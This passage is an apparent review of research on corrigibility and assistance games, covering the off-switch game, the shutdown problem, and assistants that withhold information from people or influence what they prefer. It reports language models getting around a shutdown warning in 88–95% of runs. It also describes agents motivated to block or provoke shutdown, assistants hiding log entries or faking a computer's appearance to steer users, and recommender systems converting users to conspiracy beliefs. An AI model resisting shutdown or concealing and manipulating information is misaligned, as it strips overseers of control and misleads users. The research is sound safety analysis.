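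Carey concludes that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on as few parts of the system as possible being correct, ideally one small module that engineers can check. In the off-switch game, obedience depends on the whole prior and reward function being correct.

### Obedience and autonomy

An assistant that always obeys is no better than the orders it gets. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures how much reward a robot loses by obeying. In its model, the person gives an order at each step, and the robot carries it out or does something else. The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows the order, and its *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns than it would have by following the order.

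The best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it learns what the person wants from the orders as a whole and overrules the ones that look like mistakes. Its autonomy advantage is never negative on average, and it eventually obeys only the orders that are right. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot can gain in the end, but the longer it takes to reach that gain, because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

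All this assumes that the robot's model is correct. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that describes each action by a list of features, such as price or speed, and has to learn how much the person values each one. When they added irrelevant features to the list, the robot was more obedient than with the right list, but it still reached the full advantage in time. When they left out relevant features, it was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders.

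A robot might assume that only temperature matters in a drink, and that each owner prefers either more heat or less. It would then conclude that the best drink is always the hottest or the coldest available. If an owner asked for lukewarm cocoa because a child was going to drink it, the robot would treat the request as a mistake and serve the cocoa hot. As with the shutdown command in Carey's game, no value of θ that the robot considers would make the order the best choice. If the robot had also considered safety for children, the order would have made sense to it.

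Milli and colleagues also found that a cruder way of learning can be safer than the ideal one. The ideal robot combines the person's orders with a prior, while a *maximum likelihood* robot ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the orders most probable. The maximum likelihood robot has two properties that the ideal robot lacks. It obeys a person's first order if some robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. It also makes the same choices if its designer has misjudged how reliable the person is, because that error rescales the estimate of θ without changing how the actions rank.

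The first property gives the robot a way to check its own model. It obeys all of its first ten orders and counts how many it would have obeyed if each had been the only order it had seen. If its model has the right features, that should be almost all of them. If the number is much lower, the robot has probably missed something the person cares about, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and made no difference for robots with the right ones.

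Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now, and include too many features rather than too few in the robot's model of what people want. They also propose a test that checks this model against the orders people give. Carey warns in response to this test that a system protected against some modelling errors will still be incorrigible when it has others. For instance, the test can't detect from ten orders for hot drinks that the robot's model leaves out allergies.

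### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

If an assistant stops deferring once it becomes confident, a designer could reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the assistant five separate rewards, in order of priority: waiting for the person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The higher priorities are weighted heavily enough that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer.

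If task rewards lie between −20 and 20 and have a weight of 1, Nayebi's conditions require a weight of more than 80 on deference. The assistant gains that amount by waiting and loses it by acting without approval, so the deference rewards for the two choices differ by more than 160, while the task rewards can differ by at most 40. A fridge robot built this way waits for its owner's answer even when it is 99% sure and the owner answers at random.

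That owner would get 4.85 points on average from a robot that could have earned 9.7 by acting. Nayebi proves that an assistant can defer without doing good, or do good without deferring. To guarantee that the corrigible assistant does no harm on average, Nayebi has to assume that people switch it off whenever they should expect harm, and that being off is harmless.

The second reward, for keeping the off switch working, addresses the problem in Carey's game of an assistant that bypasses the switch. But in a language model, engineers would have to train these rewards from data, so they would fall short of Carey's small, checkable module. Nayebi proves that small errors in the rewards produce only a small chance of misbehaviour. Engineers still have to make the errors small for agents that work for hours, because the available measures of truthfulness and side effects are suited to the length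 of a chat. The guarantee also counts every action without approval as a failure, so the assistant would again have to ask about each mug and cushion.

Another approach is to build an agent that is indifferent to being switched off, but this is hard to do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that scores outcomes by one measure, such as following instructions, until someone presses a button, and afterwards by another, such as shutting down cleanly. The AI will try to prevent people from pressing the button if it expects a higher score from the first measure, and try to get someone to press it, perhaps by frightening them, if it expects a higher score from the second. Engineers can scale the two measures so that the expected scores are equal, but after the first setback in its work, the AI will expect a higher score from shutting down and try to get the button pressed.

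In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about this difficulty. The goal is an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The first theorem rests on mild-looking assumptions, such as that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

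That leaves agents with no preference between the two, but ordinary indifference is too fragile, as the AI with two measures shows. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post on LessWrong, considers offering the agent chances to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. We want it to decline both, which implies *incomplete* preferences. Someone may have no preference between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains, and still have none when the mountain hotel adds a free breakfast. If they had been exactly indifferent, the breakfast would have made them prefer the mountains.

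Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers doing more work in an hour to doing less, but has no preference between working for an hour and working for a day, so it has no motive to prolong its operation. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. The agents learned to choose at random between the available run lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

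Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent with no preference about the game's length gives up too much. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent prolongs the game and collects 100, while an agent with no such preference prolongs it half the time and averages 50.5. The shortfall grows without limit as the long game's payoff rises. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this shortfall. It matters less when someone else decides how long a job lasts.

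Thorstad also defends the reasoning behind the off-switch game. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down, and an agent that would prefer to keep running may still stop when asked. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people's preferences should take it seriously. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects otherwise has to show that future agents will be badly confused about what people want, or indifferent to it. Carey's faulty assistant is confused in this way, but a typing error in an invented game is little evidence of how common such confusion will be.

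Experiments with language models offer some evidence. In one that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Telling the models why they were being shut down also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

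## When the assistant knows things the person does not

The fridge robot only had to find out whether the food was for tonight's dinner, which its owner already knew. A better robot might also have a sensor that detects spoiled meat, so it would know something its owner didn't. Neither could then tell alone whether clearing out the fridge was a good idea. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the owner knows at least as much about the plan as the robot does.

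A capable assistant will usually know things the person does not. People worry about being unable to switch machines off mainly because future machines may be powerful, and a powerful machine is likely to have more sensors than a person and to read much faster. A coding agent may have read an entire program that its user has never opened.

A *partially observable assistance game* does not assume that both players see the state of the world. After each step, each player gets their own observation, which depends on the new state and both players' actions. As before, only the person knows θ. The coordinator that turned CIRL into a single-player problem is no longer enough, because it used only what both players could see. In general, finding the best pair of policies is as hard as the team problems that Bernstein and colleagues studied.

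### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player one private observation. The rest of the game is the same as for the fridge robot with a perfectly rational owner. The assistant can act, ask or switch itself off, and there is no penalty for asking.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant has some code that another agent wrote for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it is. Running the code is worth:

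| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system just fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and says no. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and says yes. The average is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

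Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user's answers stay the same, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this pair of policies is the only optimal one, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

The whole gain comes from users with version 1.0. They would have refused legacy code that works on their machine, because they couldn't tell it from code that would crash the machine. Users with version 2.0 lose nothing, since they would have approved the legacy code anyway.

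The assistant could also tell the user which kind of code it has. The user would then approve only code that matches the system, the average would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, some optimal pair lets that player make every decision, even if neither of them knows the full state. In that pair, the assistant always waits if the person is the better-informed player and never waits if the assistant is. A player who can tell the other everything they have seen makes the other the better-informed player.

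### Between the extremes

These results suggest that an assistant should ask more often as the person learns more or the assistant learns less. Garber and colleagues show that it can instead ask less often in these cases.

In a variant of the game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
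| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the user can see only the first digit of the version number. A user who sees a 1 expects to lose from either type of code, so they say no. A user who sees a 2 says yes. The assistant's best policy is to always ask, which earns (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. Running type A without asking would lower the total by adding the +1 and the −2 to it.

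Then the user learns to read the whole version number. A user with version 1.1 now expects to gain half a point and starts saying yes. If the assistant still asks every time, the average is (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 7/6. But asking about type A code now only lets users with version 1.0 refuse code that would have helped them. The assistant therefore runs type A at once and asks only about type B. This raises the average to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often even though the user knows more.

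Making the assistant less informed can have the same effect. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs, and it asks the programmer unless there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it stops asking in both cases, and the average falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Limited communication can also make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant sees one of three things, two of which can be made arbitrarily rare. When it can't send messages, it always asks, and the average payoff is 7.5. When it can send one of two messages, it asks only in the two rare cases, using the message to tell the person which one it saw, and otherwise acts alone. This raises the average to 9.75. With three messages, it can tell the person exactly what it saw, so it can always ask again, and the average is 10.25.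 A capable assistant will usually be in the middle case, because it can pass on some of what it has read but not all of it.

In all of these games, better information or communication raises the best pair's payoff, and Garber and colleagues prove that it can never lower that payoff. More information lets the players run the code in a better set of cases, but the assistant may have to ask more often or less often to reach that set. Garber and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce the effect, and they leave open how often such games arise in practice.

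The guarantee also depends on the person understanding what the assistant's question implies. Many users would answer without wondering why the assistant had asked. Giving such a user more information can lower the payoff. In one example, the user can't tell two situations apart and approves the plan in both. The assistant has other evidence and withholds the plan when it is too risky. Once the user can tell the situations apart, they refuse the plan in one of them, even when the assistant's evidence favours it. The average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An assistant that could choose how much this user sees would have a reason to show them less.

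### Questions that nobody takes as a warning

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way and the stack will probably fall. For the operator on the floor, that is worth −840 on average, while the same move with a sound bracket is worth +430. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the move looks worth

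0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

The operator would let the robot go ahead, and would say the same if asked, unless they took the question as a sign of trouble. Asking deducts 100 points. The robot knows about the danger but expects that asking would change nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when something is wrong, its question raises the operator's estimate that something is wrong from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the robot. The total is then −100 instead of −840. The robot isn't sure that this operator minds a collapse more than a delay, but asking is worthwhile if it puts the chance of that above 100/840, or about 12%.

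Repeating the game partly fixes this problem. An operator who has seen one stack fall will stop trusting the bracket. The robot can also ask now, knowing the operator will ignore the question, so that the operator believes it next time. Tong shows when asking in this way beats always going ahead, but leaves open whether it beats letting the operator learn from accidents. The failure also happens partly because the game only lets the robot ask or go ahead. A robot that could decline the job, as the assistant can in the File Deletion Game, would have another way to avoid the accident.

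As the example shows, if an assistant asks before every action, the person can't tell from its asking which questions matter and needs some other way to find out. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies signals in the other direction, where the robot learns about a person's tastes, and how reliably they choose, from the choices they make.

### Hiding information from the person

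An assistant can also affect what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues say that an action *interferes* with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward, but given the person more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the world. For example, a full report is more informative than a copy with lines blacked out, because anyone can make the copy from the report, but a reader of the copy can't restore the missing lines.

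They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for the missing information. That person is less certain about the world, but the probabilities they assign are still correct. Someone who doesn't know the policy may assign the wrong probabilities.

An assistant has no need to interfere if it knows nothing the person doesn't and the person plays optimally. Suppose an assistant is installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 points on average, so the user doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the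 average is 0.5 points. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas RLHF can reward an agent for hiding them.

An assistant that knows something the user does not can have good reason to hide information. Suppose the user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine, and it can only remove lines from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user who sees the full list has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one, so the assistant should hide the other three. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games like this one, every optimal pair of policies includes actions that hide information from the user, even though the user plays optimally too.

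Each deletion removes information, but the assistant's overall policy for what to delete may add some. A user who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, which the full list wouldn't show. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, by comparing how much the person can learn under each policy when they know which one the assistant follows. In this sense, every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere. This result extends the rule that free information never has negative value to two cooperating players.

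If the assistant can send the user any message, it can name the compatible version without changing the list. The proof assumes that messages take no time or effort and that the user understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can write to their users, because reading takes time and people can misunderstand what they read.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a graphics machine and an ordinary one for the user. Both computers available today are ordinary, so the user's choice will show only which brand they prefer. The assistant can learn more by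 making one of them look like a graphics machine and seeing which one the user picks.

This form of interference reduces what users can learn, even if they know the assistant's policy. It is optimal only because the user acts on immediate outcomes, picking whichever computer looks better. A user who played optimally could use a code, such as picking the first computer to show a preference for graphics machines, but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. Letting the assistant send messages to the user doesn't remove the incentive to interfere, because the assistant still doesn't know the user's preference. If both can send messages freely, the user can state the preference and the assistant has no need to fake the display. Stating a preference for every decision would be tiresome, and a fake display would spare the user the trouble, but a user who took it at face value would have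 a false belief about the computer.

Human error gives the assistant a reason to interfere even when neither side has private information. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. If the user is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, the results are:

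| What the user reads | How often they choose correctly | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summary (better setting worth 4 on average) | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual's average is 3.86, so the assistant should show the summary. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long document is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The user does worse with the manual because they become careless when they learn that little is at stake. Whether a real user would do better with the summary depends on whether people make mistakes the way the Boltzmann rule assumes, and Emmons and colleagues did not test this on people.

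### The product-selection experiment

Emmons and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much an assistant should hide. A simulated person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, one that the person can see and one that only the assistant might see. The assistant can't speak, but it can hide products. The person then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the numbers they can see. Hiding a product therefore passes on some of what the assistant knows, but it also prevents the person from using what they know about that product. Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

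When the assistant saw none of its numbers, every extra product it hid lowered the reward. As it saw more numbers, hiding more products became worthwhile, up to a point. When the assistant saw two of its numbers and the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which made the choice for the person. Hiding too many products wasted what the person knew if they chose more reliably.

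A person who chooses at random earns 1 point on average. An assistant that sees two of the numbers and leaves only the most promising product on display earns about 1.21. But a person who always picks the best product on display would earn 1.33 if the assistant hid nothing. Whether the assistant takes over depends on how reliable it thinks the person is, and it can take over even when it knows less about the products than the person does.

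### When the person benefits from not being asked

An assistant that shares the person's reward may therefore skip the question or shorten the list. One reply is that this does no harm, because the assistant does it only when the person gains. Within the model this is correct, since an optimal pair earns the most reward by definition. In the File Deletion Game, for example, the user gains three-quarters of a point when the assistant does not always ask.

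Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may not include everything the person cares about. For instance, someone may want to be asked before a machine deletes their files, even if the machine would have chosen correctly. A designer could add that wish to the payoff, but would have to think of it first.

Like the defence of a robot that disables its off switch, the reply also depends on the assistant's model being right. Suppose that on version 2.0 the legacy code doesn't fail harmlessly but deletes the wrong files, which loses 20 points. The user knows this and the assistant doesn't. The assistant still runs legacy code at once, and the average falls to (3 − 20 + 0 + 5) / 4 = −3. If it always asked, the user would refuse every time and the average would be 0. (Asking wouldn't help a user who had made the same mistake as the assistant.)

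Interference can also hide the evidence of a mistake. Suppose the assistant in the product game wrongly believes that the person chooses at random, and hides four of the five products. The person earns 1.21 points instead of 1.33 and never sees what they missed. The assistant can't learn from the choice how reliable the person is, because anyone would pick the only product on display. It could therefore go on underestimating the person and making their choices indefinitely.

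A designer who wants oversight and transparency has to provide for them separately. Nayebi points out that an assistant whose reward for deference outweighs its reward for the task will wait for the person regardless of what either of them knows, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found don't arise. In the File Deletion Game, this assistant would earn 1 point instead of 7/4 if it couldn't describe the code, and up to 2 points if it could. But Nayebi's reward for truthfulness only penalises false statements, so an assistant that says nothing about the code still receives that reward in full.

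Emmons and colleagues suggest that an assistant could address interference by telling users when it has withheld something and letting them override it. The assistant could note below the short list of CUDA versions that it has hidden three incompatible ones, and include a button to show them. The user would still benefit from the assistant's knowledge, and could check the hidden versions if the one on the list didn't work.

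## Whether people have the goals the model gives them

An assistance game assumes that the person has a single, fixed reward function and knows it from the start. That may be close enough when someone wants a working copy of CUDA. It is less plausible when someone is choosing a career, or even a new tea, because they may not know yet what they like, and they may like something else next year. A designer can build some of these complications into the model, but others make it unclear what the assistant should try to achieve.

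### People who are still finding out what they like

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot has bought four new teas. Each has a fixed chance of pleasing the owner on a given morning, but neither the owner nor the robot knows these chances. Every morning the owner asks for one of the teas, and the robot brews that one or a different one. The owner then finds out whether the cup was good, but the robot hears only the requests.

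*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the player must balance trying new machines against using the best one so far. In the assistive version, the person sees the payouts but the robot makes the final choice. Regret is again the reward lost, here compared with always choosing the best option.

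Helping is easy if the owner already knows which tea is best and asks for it more often than any other. The robot can brew whichever tea the owner has requested most, and its expected total regret stays finite however long the game lasts.

The same robot can fail with an owner who is still learning. Suppose an old tea is worth half a point every morning, and a new one is worth 1 point on 80% of mornings and nothing on the rest. The owner tries the new tea first, then always asks for the tea with the better average so far. If the first cup is bad, which has a 20% chance of happening, the owner goes back to the old tea, and the robot brews only that tea from then on (if it settles ties in favour of the latest request). They then lose 0.3 points a morning on average, because the robot treats the requests as the choices of someone who knows both teas.

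A robot that knew the owner was learning would brew the new tea again from time to time. Chan and colleagues describe a robot that serves every tea at increasingly long intervals and otherwise serves the one requested most often. They prove that its average regret per morning falls towards zero for any owner who most often requests the tea with the best average so far.

They also found that the person who does best alone is not always the easiest to help. Some people follow a rule called *win-stay-lose-shift*. After a good cup they ask for the same tea again, and after a bad one they ask for a different tea at random. This is a poor way to choose tea, because even after years of tasting they abandon the best one whenever they get a bad cup of it. But the robot can work out from each request whether the last cup was good. If the owner asks for the tea the robot has just served, the cup was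 good, and otherwise it was bad. The robot therefore knows everything the owner knows about the teas, and can explore them as well as any player could.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner through 50 rounds with four options, where each round earned 1 point or nothing. The table shows how many points the robot added on average:

| How the person learns | Robot knows how the person learns | Robot assumes the person already knows the best option |
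|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Favours options that may still prove good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Plans its exploration almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, almost as low as the 3.2 the best learner had alone. The best learner did slightly worse with help, only because training didn't find the ideal robot, which would have copied the learner's requests.

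In principle, the model can still describe an owner who is learning. The owner's θ is fixed, and a designer can treat what the owner has learned so far as another hidden part of the state. But the designer then needs to know how people learn. People who usually picked the best option so far lost about 2.2 points when the robot expected either of the learners in the second and fourth rows. A robot trained for those people, however, helped all four kinds of imperfect learner, so a wrong model of learning is sometimes good enough.

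The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift also depends on the robot being able to ask for a person's choice without reducing the reward. When the robot could learn from a choice only by letting the person carry it out, the rule became less attractive, because each uninformed choice lowered the reward.

Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, reviewed it critically seven years later. Chan still thought that people often discover their preferences only through experience, and that the main result was the failure of a robot that ignores this. The finding about informative people, which the paper calls surprising, now seemed obvious to Chan. Chan also worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and pointed out that training a neural network on it does little to show how to build the idea into a practical system. Chan thought a small test with real people would have been more useful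 than most of the theorems. The table supports that judgement, because its results depend heavily on how people learn, and all five learners in it are invented.

### Biases the assistant doesn't know about

People who know what they want may still act in ways that hide it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several nights without sleep. A robot that treats the student's behaviour as a slightly noisy version of the best plan may conclude that the student likes staying up late to miss deadlines, when in fact the student underestimated the work, as people usually do.

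An assistant might try to learn a person's biases along with their preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate the two. The paper models a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

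Under the Boltzmann rule, an owner who values tea 2 points above coffee and has a β of 1 chooses tea 88% of the time. An owner who values coffee 2 points above tea and has a β of −1, meaning that they tend to choose what they like least, also chooses tea 88% of the time. The rule multiplies β by the difference in value, so reversing both signs leaves the probabilities unchanged. The robot can't tell these owners apart however many mornings it watches them, so whichever drink it decides to make, one of them would get the drink they like less.

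Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help a robot rule out the second owner, however absurd that owner seems. Describing the perverse owner takes barely more information than describing the ordinary one, because it only adds two minus signs. Other useless explanations are simpler still. For example, the owner may want nothing and just behave this way, or may want, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. A realistic account of a person, with a particular set of goals and a long list of biases, is much more complicated than either.

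People work out each other's goals every day. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem, because people share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. A designer has to put such assumptions into the machine, since it can't get them from observation.

Some of these assumptions are controversial. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the bandit problem to people who avoid risk, and treats their risk aversion as a bias for the robot to eliminate. But someone who takes a certain £40 over an even chance of £100 may dislike gambling. The robot can't tell from that choice alone whether it reflects a bias or a preference, and whether the robot should correct it depends on which it is.

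Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions would be enough. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the robot knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned from simulated behaviour how the person plans. Learning the person's bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

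Engineers have had better results when they list the possible biases in advance. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, describes an assistant that only gives advice, such as "have you considered visiting this museum?". The person can take or ignore the advice, and the assistant uses each response to update its beliefs about the person's goals and biases together.

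In one test, simulated tourists planned a day trip from 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. A robot that didn't account for the bias could mistake these refusals for a lack of interest. One adviser inferred whether each tourist had the bias. From 18 interactions onwards, tourists with this adviser had significantly better trips than tourists who planned alone or had a robot that chose for them, including one that watched for a while and then took over. A version of the adviser that could also change the plan itself did better still, but the tourists could not stop it from making bad changes. Versions that assumed everyone or no one had the bias did worse than the adviser that inferred it.

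In a second test, simulated managers stocked three products for 50 rounds and consistently overestimated or underestimated demand:

| Who decides | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The manager, without help | 123.7 |
| The robot, after watching the manager for 10 rounds | 165.6 |
| The manager, with advice | 185.5 |
| The robot, knowing the true reward from the start | 187.6 |

Part of the advantage comes from the person's ability to reject bad advice, which protects them when the assistant has misunderstood their goals. It doesn't protect someone whose bias makes the bad advice attractive. The results also don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the designers gave the assistant a model of which biases were possible and how they worked. The simulated people behaved exactly according to that model, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when it is wrong.

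A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a rational driver who merges and stays in lane whether or not they like to go fast, so the robot learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. In simulations of seven or more kinds of departure from rationality, all but one could improve the robot's inference at some strengths, provided the robot had the right model of the bias. When the robot assumed that a biased person made only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than its starting guess.

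### Preferences that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) uses the example of Alice to introduce a problem that more information about her doesn't solve. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant may understand both requests perfectly and still not know what to do.

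In a *dynamic reward MDP*, θ can change at each step, and the machine's actions can affect how it changes. Here θ includes everything that affects how the person judges events, such as beliefs and moods. If one policy is best according to every θ the person might come to have, the machine should follow it, but often no such policy exists.

Bob, for instance, doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, and the first one is worth −100 points to him. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth +100. One theory a day for three days therefore totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. A system that maximizes the sum of how Bob feels at each moment will convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

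A system that judges everything by Bob's original preferences, his first θ, can still try to influence him. It leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer and later has doubts, it works to bring him back. Such a system can also change people in ways that make them unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his first ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him in that life, even though it scores −10 points a day under his new preferences.

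Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each:

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person judges it at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Reward as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Reward as the person judged it at the start | Early views become permanent, or the person ends up miserable |
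| Reward by the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still influence them badly |
| Reward at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | Often the system can do nothing |
| Reward at the next step only | The system is less capable, and may still influence people |
| Reward by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which set that is |
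| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every possible set of preferences | Often the system can do nothing |

They regard standard RLHF as closest to the second, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery may already have swayed them.

Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. It would protect Bob, because the system benefits from converting him only after three days. But a system that looks only one step ahead will show people clickbait, which gets a click today and makes them trust its recommendations less tomorrow. A system that looks further ahead can take that loss of trust into account.

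A defender of assistance games could try to restore a fixed θ by letting it cover whole life histories. Bob might have a stable preference that his opinions change because of good evidence and not because of a recommendation system. The assistant would then serve that preference, and converting him would count as a loss. Carroll and colleagues agree that their model can't represent such preferences directly and that adding them could be useful. But people also change their minds about what a good way to change their minds is, and a believer in conspiracies may sincerely think that the videos were good evidence. The designer still has to decide which version of the person the assistant should defer to.

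We can't make that decision from the numbers alone. Suppose a child hates piano practice, valuing it at −100, but will come to love it and value it at +100. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, yet many parents would insist on the lessons. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in the fact that people manage to help friends, pupils and patients in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

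### Values without a common scale

Even at a single moment, a person may not have preferences that a single number can represent. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct resolution. But a reward function ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin was right, no reward function can fully capture what people value, and there is no correct θ for an assistant to learn.

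*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) combines this argument with two others. One is David Hume's observation that facts alone never establish what ought to be, so records of what people chose can't show what they should have chosen. The other is that capable systems change the world in ways that alter what our words for values mean. For example, "consent" once meant that a user had explicitly agreed. If an assistant wins people's trust because trusting users are easier to help, they may agree to things they would otherwise have refused, and the old definition doesn't account for this influence. Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each problem relies on something that one of the other problems rules out, and counts assistance games among the approaches that fail.

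Engineers often respond to conflicting values by keeping several scores instead of one. A system that moderates online posts could score each possible decision separately for free expression, safety and accuracy, and discard only those that are worse than another on some scores and better on none. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem. Several decisions will usually remain, and the system has only three ways to pick one. Weighing the scores against each other brings back the common scale, choosing arbitrarily gives up on following human values, and asking a person isn't practical for every decision.

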